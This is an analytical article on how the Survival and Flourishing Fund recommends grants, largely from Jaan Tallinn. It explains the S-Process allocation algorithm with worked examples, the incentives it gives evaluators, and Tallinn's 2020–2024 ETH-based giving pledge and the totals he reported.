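# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn publish about their grants

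## The fund, its main donor and the documents they publish

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for groups that work on the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life. Most of the money goes to groups concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. For each round, SFF collects applications, recruits a panel of evaluators and turns their numerical judgements into recommended grant amounts. One or more donors pay the grants. For most of SFF's history the main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money at Skype.

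SFF publishes how its procedure works and how much nearly every recipient got, but it seldom gives its reasons. The 2025 results list $103,000 for Forethought Research and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. To find out why the amounts differ, a reader has to piece together several kinds of document, which different people wrote for other purposes.

### Jaan Tallinn and the start of the fund

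Tallinn, born in the Estonian capital in 1972, co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then used similar technology to help build Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces his worry about superhuman AI to an early investment in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and gave money to older organisations in the field. In 2020 he told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, so he has funded critics of an industry he partly owned. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) calls that position "unusual", which seems fair.

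Before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) existed, some of Tallinn's grants to organisations went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity co-founded by the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch. BERI decided to hand this work to other teams, and in 2019 it gave about $2 million that had come from Tallinn to start SFF. Critch set up the fund with Tallinn's support and co-developed its allocation procedure, the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process").

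SFF and BERI shared a founder and a donor, and outsiders easily confused them. A reviewer of AI safety charities described SFF as a fund advised by BERI's board of directors, and a member of that board wrote in to correct this. At the time, SFF listed two advisors, Critch and a software engineer. Only Critch was still on BERI's board, as the engineer had left earlier that year. The board member added that taking part in SFF's evaluations would be a major conflict of interest, since BERI gets a lot of its funding through SFF's rounds. BERI was still funded this way in 2026, when the results listed $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from a second donor. A third body with a similar name, Survival and Flourishing Projects, made smaller grants to individuals, according to the reference entry *Survival and Flourishing*.

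Estonian World puts the total funding at about $150 million, given to more than 300 projects. The round totals in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* support that figure, coming to roughly $146 million from late 2019 on with the 2025 round added. Not all of the money was Tallinn's, since other donors joined several rounds. The 2026 Main Round alone then added $63.64 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, and this time the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz contributed alongside Tallinn.

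### Who recommends, who pays and who receives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it is "not a grantmaking entity" and only publishes recommendations, so it rejects the phrase "an SFF grant", which people in the field use loosely. Its own announcements are less strict, and one from 2024 describes SFF as "making some grants" through a committee. SFF does have an account in its name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but this is a donor-advised fund, in which the host charity legally owns the money and the account holder advises on where it should go. As a result, grantees report to whoever disburses the money, if to anyone, and SFF in general does not track what they do afterwards. An outsider should therefore not expect SFF to have a record of how each grant turned out.

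The donors are called Funders. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, they have included the entrepreneurs Jed McCaleb and Blake Borgeson, and the Future of Life Institute. As a Funder, Tallinn decides how much weight each evaluator's judgement gets, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final grant amounts.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It builds the software used to run the rounds. It also pays out some of the grants, specifically those to for-profit companies and those of the committee just mentioned. SFC's job advertisement *Full-Stack Software Engineer* lists Critch as co-owner, Ethan Ashkie as chief executive and Tallinn as the company's current client. Tallinn therefore pays the company that maintains the software used to advise him. This is not improper, but it means SFF is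 not independent of its main donor.

SFF calls its evaluators Recommenders. It draws up a list of candidates with the Funders and invites people for a single round, so the panel changes every time. Of the twelve who served in 2025, nine let SFF publish their names, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has already won a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster award made by one of a separate group of trusted individuals.

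The receiving charity is often not the group that applied. SFF cannot recommend money to an individual researcher, or to a non-profit project without charity status, unless an established charity agrees to act as fiscal sponsor. Ashgro, one such sponsor, says that the project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which hires the project's leader and keeps a percentage of the funding. In 2025 Ashgro was the receiving charity for seven recommendations and half of another.

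Adding up grants by receiving charity can greatly overstate how much was recommended for a charity's own work. In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received a recommendation of $1,311,000 for itself. It was also the receiving charity for four other projects, whose recommendations totaled $1,197,000. Including them would nearly double Lightcone's apparent share.

### What they publish

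The record consists of these kinds of document:

- Descriptions of the procedure. A short one stands in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recommenders draw a "marginal utility function" for each application and revise it as they talk to each other, while the Funder draws similar curves for deferring to each Recommender.
- Application announcements, which come out before a round. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered an estimated $20 million to $40 million across a Main Round and three themed rounds (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement), and pointed applicants to Tallinn's priorities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* summarises these. They include restrictions on AI, such as liability laws and off-switches, and constructive work, such as AI that assists human intelligence.
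- Recommendations tables, which come out after a round. The 2025 table has a row for each recipient, with the amount, the charity that receives it and a purpose.
- A cumulative list of grants since 2019, which SFF keeps on its website. It is plainer than the tables for single rounds, and SFF revises it. The 2025 announcement has $101,000 going to the University of Toronto; in the cumulative list the same sum is split between Toronto and the University of Michigan.
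- Suggestions for other donors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends amounts beyond what Tallinn chose to fund.
- Tallinn's own philanthropy page, with his policies and a giving commitment for 2020 to 2024, which he introduced in a short post, Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. A brief post each spring has reported the previous year's result. An example is Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.
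- Posts by people who took part. Mowshowitz published a long account of a 2021 round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who approved Speculation Grants and was not a Recommender, announced the job to his readers under the title Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, explaining that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute.

Marginal utility, the central term in the first of these, is the value of the next dollar, given what a recipient already has. Suppose a Recommender is looking at two research groups. Group A's first $100,000 would keep its staff employed, and the Recommender scores each of those dollars at 10. Its next $100,000 would pay for a new hire who might not work out, and scores 4 a dollar. Beyond that, A has no good use for money. Group B's first $100,000 scores 6 a dollar and its second scores 2.

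With $200,000 to give, the best plan is to give A the first $100,000 and B the second, because B's value of 6 is then higher than A's 4. Both groups end up with the same amount, even though the Recommender values A more than B at every level of funding. A third $100,000 would go to A. The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to what an evaluator thinks of the recipient. A small grant may mean that the evaluator had little enthusiasm for the group, that the group needed little, or that it had already raised the rest elsewhere.

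Tallinn uses his own term, "endpoint grant", in his yearly posts. In the 2024 overview he reports $51 million of endpoint grants "plus $2.0M in admin overhead and philanthropic software development", so the term seems to cover money that goes to recipients and exclude the cost of running the grantmaking, which presumably includes paying SFC's programmers. He also keeps 2024 grants that were slow to pay out separate from his count for early 2025, so the year of a grant is not necessarily the year in which the money arrived. The post does not make clear whether a donation to a fund that passes the money on to others counts as an endpoint grant.

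Endpoint grants are also a wider category than SFF grants. The first yearly post, *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2021), reports that they were made "mostly via SFF's grant rounds". Tallinn has also backed the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as a joint effort of AI developers and philanthropists. His totals therefore measure something different from SFF's, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

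### What a row contains and what a reason would add

Here is the 2025 row for Forethought Research, which studies AI strategy, with its columns turned into lines:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the money | Jaan Tallinn |
| Amount from the Main track | $66,000 |
| Amount from the Freedom track | $6,000 |
| Amount from the Fairness track | $17,000 |
| Amount from the "Mean" | $14,000 |
| Total recommended | $103,000 |
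| Speculation Grant awarded earlier | $40,000 |
| Receiving charity | Forethought Research |
| Purpose | General support |

Main, Freedom and Fairness are the three groups of Recommenders in that round, and "Mean" is a simulated Recommender that averages them all. A reader can see that each group contributed, the Main group the most, and that someone had approved $40,000 before the round ended.

The last line gives the purpose as "General support", and every purpose in the 2025 table begins with those words. They allow the recipient to spend the money on whatever its work requires, but give no reason for the grant. Where a sponsor holds the money, SFF adds the project's name, as in "General support of AI Safety Camp". A few entries elsewhere in the cumulative list are more specific. In 2024, for example, the Center for AI Safety received $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry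 and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls. Even that entry doesn't explain why this group should receive the money or why the amount was $300,000.

A grant rationale is a written explanation of why someone made a particular grant. On Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers post their decisions, Alexandra Bates gave Forethought $50,000 and wrote that it does "some of the best AI related futurism and strategy work". She added that the group seemed at least somewhat short of funding. Her short rationale separates how good she thinks the group is from how much difference more money would make, while the $103,000 figure combines the two.

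In a note on the same site about a $150,000 grant to the Australian group Lyptus Research, Joel Becker rates the person he is backing very highly and admits that colleagues, one of whom he names, heavily influenced his view. Readers therefore know not to count Becker and the named colleague as two independent endorsements. SFF's table doesn't show whether opinions are independent. A group's row would look the same whether several Recommenders had each formed their opinion alone or had all listened to the same friend.

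In SFF's defence, no single person chooses its amounts. Bates could explain her $50,000 because she chose it. The $103,000 came from the curves of up to twelve people and the weight Tallinn gave each of them, and it may not be the sum anyone thought was right. Still, each Recommender had some view of Forethought and could have written it down.

Some of the relevant writing exists but is private. On an older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked each applicant for a plan for impact in one to three sentences. Even an answer that short would tell an outsider more than the purpose column does. In its 2026 announcement, the fund promises to show applications only to its advisors, affiliates, evaluators and other Funders, and not to share the materials or its own evaluations any further without the applicant's permission. Only groups that win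 a recommendation can get feedback.

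## 2019 to 2021: how the S-Process turns scores into grant amounts

SFF first ran the S-Process on a spreadsheet. In the last quarter of 2019, six Recommenders used it to advise two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself, on how to give away $2.01 million. Two years later the spreadsheet had become an app and the round total had grown to $9.6 million, but the method was much the same. Recommenders score the applications, each Funder scores the Recommenders, and the software uses both sets of scores to divide the money.

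SFF's announcements describe the S-Process in about a paragraph. In these years, they cover who enters which inputs but not how the curves are converted into grant amounts. The most detailed account of that step is a forum comment by someone who had taken part in the process, and it is specific enough that a reader can work through the calculation by hand.

### From a spreadsheet to an app

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) uses the word "simulation" because, before committing any money, a Funder can see which grants would result from trusting one evaluator more and another less.

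A Funder's marginal utility curves determine how much money each Recommender directs. Funders can adjust their curves during the round, as Recommenders can (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). The most detailed official description came later, in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). By then, Recommenders chose their discussion topics by approval voting, in which everyone can vote for as many topics as they like, and their scores became final at the end of the last meeting.

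The panels were small and shared members, and some of the people who designed the S-Process also scored applications with it. Critch sat on the first panel. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and built the S-Process in collaboration with SFF, is a named Recommender for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and both rounds of 2021.

In every round from 2019 to 2021 whose announcement is cited here, SFF let funders make "some final adjustments" to the grant amounts. SFF sets no limit on these adjustments and does not mark them in the results. Funders can also use what they learn in a round to make grants that the S-Process did not endorse.

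The results for late 2021 suggest that the adjustments can be large. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists only one grant each for two of the three Funders: $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation to Lightcone, and $250,000 from Jed McCaleb to a collaboration between BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Six evaluators with different tastes are unlikely to send all of a Funder's money to one place in a round sum. Half a year earlier, in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), McCaleb's $243,000 was spread over seven recipients in grants of $14,000 to $82,000, which looks much more like the output of a simulation. My best guess is that the two smaller Funders each took over part of a grant that the simulation had already produced.

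In the 2019 round, any one Recommender could also veto the group's endorsement of a grant. A Funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the published list. SFF promised to eventually show all of its own grants on its homepage, endorsed or not, but made no such promise for Tallinn's. The lists for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1 may therefore omit grants that Tallinn or McCaleb made as a result of those rounds.

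We cannot tell from the totals whether any grants are missing from the lists. For 2019-Q4 and both 2021 rounds, the listed grants add up exactly to SFF's reported total, so SFF probably calculated the total from the list. For 2020-H2, the listed grants add up to $3.605 million, which is $20,000 less than the reported $3.625 million. The difference could be a vetoed grant, a grant that fell through or an arithmetic error.

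SFF dropped the veto from its announcement in the second half of 2021. By 2023 it was using asterisks instead, one for each Recommender who wanted to publicly disendorse a grant. This is better for readers because the disputed grant stays on the list.

### The rule for each $1,000

The forum comment appears under *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A reader asked for a proper write-up of the S-Process, ideally with code or pseudocode. The person who replied knew of no write-up and summarized the process from memory, warning that they had been involved in only one part of it and that "my memory or understanding might be awry".

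According to this participant, a Recommender sets three values for each application:

- what the first dollar is worth;
- the amount of funding at which a further dollar is worth nothing;
- optionally, how the curve bends between these two points.

Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the value of each further dollar falls to zero at $100,000. On a straight line, the dollar at the $50,000 mark is worth 5. If the group needs almost the whole sum to pay one salary, a Recommender might want a curve that is still at 8 at that mark and drops steeply afterwards. If the group urgently needs a little money and has only vague plans for the rest, a curve that has fallen to 2 by then would fit better. The participant does not give the formula for the bend.

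A Funder sets the same three values for each Recommender. The software then hands out the money $1,000 at a time:

1. The next $1,000 goes to the Recommender the Funder values most at that point.
2. That Recommender passes it to the organisation they value most at that point.
3. All the values update, and the software repeats the procedure with the next $1,000.

In the third step, the Funder's value for the Recommender falls because that Recommender has now directed more money. The organisation's value also falls for every Recommender, including those who gave it nothing, because it has received more money.

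SFF's own texts confirm the two layers of curves, the discussions and the final adjustments. The three values, the $1,000 steps and the rule of always picking the highest value come from the participant, although Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the second 2021 round also describes three settings and turns of $1,000. The published amounts are also consistent with $1,000 steps. All 29 grants on the 2019-Q4 list are multiples of $10,000, and later lists include sums such as $23,000 and $1,207,000. This is weak evidence, since SFF could have rounded the amounts.

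The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 description of the algorithm appears to conflict with the participant's rule. It says that Recommenders allocate money by "taking turns". The participant's rule produces the same pattern if the Funder has the same curve for every Recommender, because each time a Recommender directs $1,000, the Funder's value for that person drops slightly below the others and someone else goes next. If the curves differ, the rule gives the most trusted Recommender several turns in a row at the beginning. A strict rotation would give different amounts in that case, and SFF's description is too short to show which version the software used.

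Habryka describes the same structure from the Funder's side in a conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. Each Recommender in effect states the order in which they would fund organisations, over a wide range of amounts. The Funder then decides whom to defer to, and a slider at the end sets the total. Moving it up by a million dollars shows which grants the extra million would pay for. (An AI edited the transcript for readability, so his exact wording is uncertain.)

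### A worked example

In this example, there is a Funder with $60,000, two Recommenders, R1 and R2, and three organisations, A, B and C. To keep the example short, all the curves are straight lines and the money moves in steps of $10,000. Let *y* be the amount a Recommender has directed so far and *x* the amount an organisation has received from anyone, both in thousands of dollars.

The Funder values R1 at 10 − 0.1*y* and R2 at 7.5 − 0.1*y*, so R1 has a head start. The Recommenders value the organisations as follows:

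| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 − 0.2*x* | 5 − 0.1*x* | 0 |
| R2 | 4 − 0.1*x* | 0 | 9 − 0.1*x* |

R1 likes A best and B second, and sees no value in C. R2 likes C best, has a mild interest in A and sees no value in B. The six steps go like this:

| Step | Funder's value of R1 | Funder's value of R2 | Who allocates | Their values for A, B, C | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | R1 | 10, 5, 0 | A |
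| 2 | 9 | 7.5 | R1 | 8, 5, 0 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | R1 | 6, 5, 0 | A |
| 4 | 7 | 7.5 | R2 | 1, 0, 9 | C |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 | R1 | 4, 5, 0 | B |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | R2 | 1, 0, 8 | C |

A ends up with $30,000, B with $10,000 and C with $20,000. R1 has directed $40,000 and R2 $20,000. If the Funder had only $30,000 to give, it would all have gone to A, and R2 would not have had a turn. If the Funder had $90,000, each organisation would have received $10,000 more.

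An alternative is to average the two Recommenders' scores and give each step to the organisation with the highest average. The averages start at 7 for A, 2.5 for B and 4.5 for C. A gets the first two steps, C gets the third, and the two divide the rest. A and C end up with $30,000 each, and B gets nothing.

It would be wrong to credit the whole difference to the S-Process, however, because a plain average also ignores the Funder's preference for R1. These are the results, in thousands of dollars, when the Funder's trust changes too:

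| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Process, as above | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| S-Process, Funder trusts R1 and R2 equally | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| S-Process, Funder's two curves swapped | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Plain average | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average with R1 counted twice | 40 | 10 | 10 |

With equal trust, the S-Process happens to give the same result as the plain average. In the original example, R1 directed twice as much money as R2, so the last row is the fairest comparison. B gets $10,000 either way. C, which only R2 likes, loses half of its grant to A, which both like at least a little.

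The first real round shows how much a grant's size can depend on the Funder. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supply after a global catastrophe, was listed to receive $130,000 from Tallinn and $10,000 from SFF. The Center for Applied Rationality was listed to receive $50,000 from Tallinn and $150,000 from SFF. The same six people had evaluated the applications for both Funders, so the difference must come from the Funders' curves, their final adjustments or the order in which their money entered the spreadsheet.

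### Why one enthusiast is enough

SFF says in its announcements that the system generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that everyone is excited to fund. In the example, R2's score of zero for B does not hurt B, because R1 can spend without consulting R2's scores. A low score only means that a Recommender will not spend their own share on that organisation.

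The effect is stronger on a panel of six, the size SFF used in these years. Suppose one Recommender scores an unusual project at 9 and the other five score it at 0, while all six score a conventional project at 2. The unusual project averages 1.5, so a system that averaged scores would fund the conventional one first. In the S-Process, the Recommender who gave the unusual project a 9 funds it on their first turn.

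One enthusiastic Recommender is not always enough to get an organisation funded, though. R1 was the only supporter of B in every version of the example, and B got nothing when the Funder trusted both Recommenders equally, because R1's share ran out while A was still the better use of it. An organisation needs a Recommender who ranks it near the top of their list or has enough money to reach it further down.

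This also lets Recommenders specialise, as the forum participant points out. Someone who knows nothing about biosecurity can leave those applications blank without hurting their chances. Habryka complains to Chen that SFF still wants every Recommender to read every application, which he considers a senseless burden. He seems right about the mechanics, though a second reader can still catch a mistake and raise it in discussion.

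The main weakness of the design is that one Recommender's mistake can be enough to fund a poor project. Suppose each of six Recommenders independently has a 10 percent chance of badly overrating such a project. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. Averaging the scores would usually dilute the error, but in the S-Process the others have to change that Recommender's mind, or the Funder has to step in. The old veto would not have helped much, since it only removed the grant from the list.

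One commenter under Chen's post still thinks the S-Process is safer than Manifund's system, in which each grantmaker spends a budget alone, because the other Recommenders can object before the money moves. That should stop grants that many people can see are bad. Chen replies that a decision in a few days can let someone quit their job and start a project, while SFF's rounds take months. Both points seem correct, and the choice between the systems depends on whether bad grants or missed projects do more damage.

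### Whether honest scores pay

The forum participant also believed that the S-Process gives evaluators less incentive to be dishonest than other systems do. This belief is well founded for exaggeration.

Suppose R1 multiplies every score by ten. A now starts at 100 and B at 50, but R1 still rates A twice as good as B and spends the money as before. R1 gets no extra turns, because the Funder's choice between R1 and R2 depends on the Funder's own curves. The participant mentions this property as a convenience, because Recommenders need not agree on what a score of 10 means. It also stops a Recommender from gaining influence by multiplying every score. Under the plain average, R1's inflated scores would outweigh R2's, giving A $40,000, B $20,000 and C nothing.

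(The participant's phrase is that the process is "invariant under a linear transformation". Strictly, that is true of multiplying. Adding 5 to every score keeps R1's ranking the same, but it also moves the points at which the curves reach zero, and those points mean that a further dollar is worthless.)

Exaggerating one organisation's value does not help either. If R1 pretends that B is wonderful, R1's share stays the same size but goes to B instead of A, which is a worse choice, and R2's scores do not change.

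Understating works differently. In the same example, suppose R2 also values A highly, with a curve of 12 − 0.2*x*, so that A is now both Recommenders' favourite. If both are honest, the grants do not change. R1 goes first and gives A $30,000. By then A is worth only 6 to R2, so R2 spends everything on C and gives nothing to A. The participant warns that what an evaluator ends up funding can look odd because others have already paid for their favourites.

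R1, who pays for all of A's grant, might notice that R2 would have been willing to help. Suppose R1 understates A's value by reporting 4.4 − 0.05*x* instead of the true curve. R1's first three turns now go to B, A and B. When R2's turn comes, A has only $10,000, and R2 still values A at 10 and C at 9, so R2 gives to A. R1 then brings A up to $30,000, and R2's last turn goes to C. The final grants are $30,000 for A, $20,000 for B and $10,000 for C. A gets the same amount as before, but R2 now pays for a third of it. R1 uses the savings to double B's grant, and C gets less because R2 gave to A.

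So the design leaves an incentive to misreport, at least for people who share a favourite. It also puts the most trusted Recommender in an awkward position, because going first means paying for the obvious choices, while later Recommenders can spend on their own discoveries.

The trick can backfire. If R2 has only the original mild interest in A, R2 doesn't make up the difference, and each organisation gets $20,000. By R1's true scores, this is worse than scoring honestly, because $10,000 has moved from A, where it was worth 6 per dollar, to B, where it is worth 4. If both Recommenders love A and both score it at zero in the hope that the other will pay, A gets nothing.

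R1 therefore needs to know R2's scores fairly well to gain from cheating. The S-Process makes this easier than a secret ballot would, because Recommenders read each other's notes, discuss their evaluations and can change their scores until late in the round. The same openness also makes cheating easier to spot. According to the forum participant, Funders read the notes and review recordings of the discussions before they set their own curves. They could therefore notice if a Recommender praised A in a meeting and then marked it down.

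Habryka gives this as one reason the Funder should move last. He tells Chen that the Funder has to take some responsibility for checking whether Recommenders rank an organisation low because they expect others to fund it. This safeguard is sensible but not strong. An honest Recommender may also lower a score after a discussion, and a reported curve of 4.4 − 0.05*x* does not look suspicious by itself, so the safeguard depends on how closely a busy donor reads the notes.

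The Funder sees each Recommender's reasoning before deciding how much money that Recommender directs. A Recommender who wants a larger share could therefore lean towards the Funder's known opinions, especially on applications they care little about. No formula can remove that incentive, because the Funder's curve is meant to let Recommenders whose judgement the Funder trusts direct more money.

How often any of this happened is unknown. Checking would require a Recommender's early and final scores and what they had said about the applications.

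### What SFF left out

The announcements from 2019-Q4, 2020-H2, the two 2021 rounds, 2023-H1 and 2025 include no code, worked examples or real curves. A reader commenting on the post that introduced Tallinn's 2020 pledge suggested that a worked example would help people give feedback. The reader added that if the aim was an open-source system, SFF could pay people to find its flaws, as software companies do.

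SFF may have had something like that in mind. In 2019 it wrote that the spreadsheet system was "still being developed for broader use", and in 2025 it used the same words about the app. Public explanations have improved in the meantime. A later reply in the forum thread links to a page about the S-Process on SFF's website, and Habryka mentions video explanations by Critch and a demonstration app that anyone can try. Even so, Chen, who runs a grantmaking platform and had just applied to SFF, told Habryka he still did not quite understand how the process worked.

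A demonstration of the S-Process can't explain a particular grant without the scores that went into it. Since the first round, SFF has allowed Recommenders to share their own inputs, both initial and final, as long as they protect the privacy of applicants and of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. But it is hard to publish a score for a named applicant without revealing something about that applicant. And if five of six Recommenders released their curves, a determined reader could use those curves and the grants to work out the sixth Recommender's. SFF acknowledges this risk and asks people not to try.

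Readers cannot work backwards from the grant amounts to the scores without any of the curves. In the example, A received $30,000, B $10,000 and C $20,000 both when R2 had a mild interest in A and when A was R2's favourite.

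## 2020 onward: Tallinn's pledge and his yearly reports

Applicants can't plan around a round's total because the Funder settles it last. Tallinn gave them a firmer basis for planning from 2020 to 2024 by publicly promising a minimum for each year. He reported the following spring whether he had met it.

Tallinn promised that in each of the five years he would make endpoint grants worth at least 20,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, valued at that year's lowest price. He set out the terms on his philanthropy page and announced them on LessWrong in a single sentence that began "for common knowledge". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A promise of that kind helps charities decide whether to hire someone, and helps other donors who want to know how much money is coming into the field.

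Nothing except his reputation enforced the pledge. Anyone can check the price of ETH, but the figures for his giving are his own.

### How the lowest-price rule works

Tallinn's commitment for each year is 20,000 times the lowest price of one ETH that year. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so the commitment was $14,362,200, or about $14.4 million.

That is much less than 20,000 ETH was worth for most of 2021. The price was lowest in the first days of January, then climbed steeply, and averaged roughly $2,800 over the year. At that average, 20,000 ETH would have been worth about $56 million, almost four times the actual commitment. Tallinn reported $22 million of grants, which is well above his commitment and about 40 percent of that $56 million.

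The rule makes more sense in a year when the price falls. ETH started 2022 at around $3,700, so 20,000 coins were worth about $74 million. By June the price was down to about $1,000. If Tallinn had tied his pledge to the January price and waited until June to sell, he would have had to sell more than 70,000 coins. Because he tied it to the year's lowest price instead, 20,000 coins were enough to cover the pledge on any day of the year, leaving aside taxes and fees. For a donor with most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, this was a sensible way to avoid promising money he might not have.

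The recipients carried the risk instead, because the commitment could only fall during the year. A charity that read the pledge in January 2022 might have hoped for about $74 million, but by summer the pledge had fallen to about $20 million. The exact figure was not certain until 31 December, too late for charities to use it in their planning.

Over several years, though, the rule also benefited recipients. Tallinn's commitment grew from roughly $2 million in 2020 to $42 million in 2024 because ETH rose in value, without any new promise from him. If he had pledged a fixed $2 million a year, he could have kept all of that gain.

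### Five years of commitments and grants

Tallinn exceeded his commitment every year:

| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Reported giving | Giving divided by commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $107 | about $2.15M | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.5 |
| 2022 | about $995 | $19.9M | $23M | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M | 1.2 |

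The price and commitment for 2020 are estimates. In his first report, Tallinn gave the total of $4.3 million and wrote that it beat his minimum "by about 2x". That implies a minimum of about $2.15 million. Dividing this by 20,000 gives a lowest price of about $107, close to where ETH traded during the market crash of March 2020. The 2022 price in the table also comes from dividing the commitment by 20,000.

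The commitments total about $102 million, and the reported giving totals about $144 million. Almost two thirds of that giving was in 2023 and 2024.

The lowest price on a given day varies slightly between exchanges, and a $10 difference changes the commitment by $200,000. These differences were far too small to affect whether he met the commitment in any year. Even in 2022, when he beat it by the smallest proportion, he would have missed it only if the lowest price had been about $155 higher.

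The pledge did not determine how much Tallinn gave. Between 2022 and 2023 the commitment rose by a fifth, while his giving nearly doubled. He does not explain the jump in his brief post on 2023. A stricter pledge, such as one valuing 20,000 ETH at average prices, might have mattered more, since it would have exceeded what he gave in every year except 2023.

### What he counts as a grant

Tallinn's report on 2021 helps clarify what counts as an "endpoint grant". He noted that the $22 million included $1.9 million to organisations that pass money on to others: the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF", presumably the Patient Philanthropy Fund. He thought some of that $1.9 million probably did not belong in the 2021 total.

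So a gift to such a fund seems to count only once the fund has passed it on. Suppose Tallinn gives a fund $1 million in November, and the fund awards $600,000 of it to research groups before the end of the year. The endpoint grants for that year are $600,000, and the other $400,000 counts when the fund awards it. Without this rule, a donor could meet a yearly pledge by giving money to a fund that holds on to it. The Patient Philanthropy Fund would be an extreme case, since its purpose is to invest donations and spend them in the distant future.

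Tallinn did not work out how much of the $1.9 million to subtract, because he was far enough above his commitment that it made no difference. Even without the full $1.9 million, he would have given $20.1 million against a commitment of $14.4 million. But the published total for 2021 is somewhat too high by his own definition, which matters when comparing it with other years.

Tallinn also changed how he reports administrative costs. His posts on 2020 and 2021 do not list them separately. For 2023 he reported $44 million of endpoint grants, or $43.2 million without software development and administration. The $51 million he reported for 2024 excludes $2.0 million of overhead and software.

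The two headline figures therefore measure different things:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $44M | $51M | 16% |
| Grants only | $43.2M | $51M | 18% |
| Grants and costs | $44M | $53M | 20% |

Overhead and software costs rose from $0.8 million to $2.0 million in one year, while the grants grew by less than a fifth. These costs still made up less than 4 percent of the combined total in 2024. Tallinn does not break down the $2.0 million, so readers can't tell how much of it went into the S-Process app.

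A change of wording may also be significant. In the reports on 2020 and 2021, Tallinn wrote that he "made" the grants, while in those on 2023 and 2024 he wrote that his donations "funded" them. The later wording would fit money that he gave to an intermediary, such as a donor-advised fund, before it reached charities. He may equally have just varied his phrasing.

In the 2021 report, Tallinn also mentioned a "substantial charitable project" that was under way but missing from the year's figures, and said he might add it retroactively in a later report. He thought this likely if the price of ETH held up, because the S-Process alone could not handle such an amount. When he wrote this in April 2022, ETH was trading near $3,000, which would have put that year's commitment at almost $60 million, while SFF's most recent round had recommended $9.6 million. The price then fell sharply, and the commitment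 was a third of that $60 million. Tallinn does not mention the project in his short posts on 2023 and 2024.

### Gifts outside SFF

The remark about the S-Process shows that Tallinn never meant to give only through SFF. In his posts on 2021, 2023 and 2024, he does not say how much he gave through SFF's rounds and how much he gave elsewhere.

Some of the other gifts are publicly known, including his support for the AI Safety Fund and his early funding of the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. TIME magazine singled out the last two when it put him on its 2026 list of philanthropists, according to Estonian World.

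The philanthropy page lists individual grants with their purposes, while the yearly posts consist mostly of totals. The list is in date order, and readers cannot sort it by amount. After the 2023 report, one reader went through the page and posted the year's ten largest donations as a comment.

The page also influences SFF's own rounds. When SFF refers applicants to Tallinn's priorities, groups learn what the main donor wants before the Recommenders read any applications. Presumably some groups will adjust their plans and others won't apply. If a round then favours liability laws or off-switches for AI, that partly reflects who applied and what they proposed, as well as the Recommenders' opinions.

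### What he explains in comments

Tallinn explains more in his answers to readers' questions under his posts than in the posts themselves. The answers are about his giving in general and rarely about a particular recipient.

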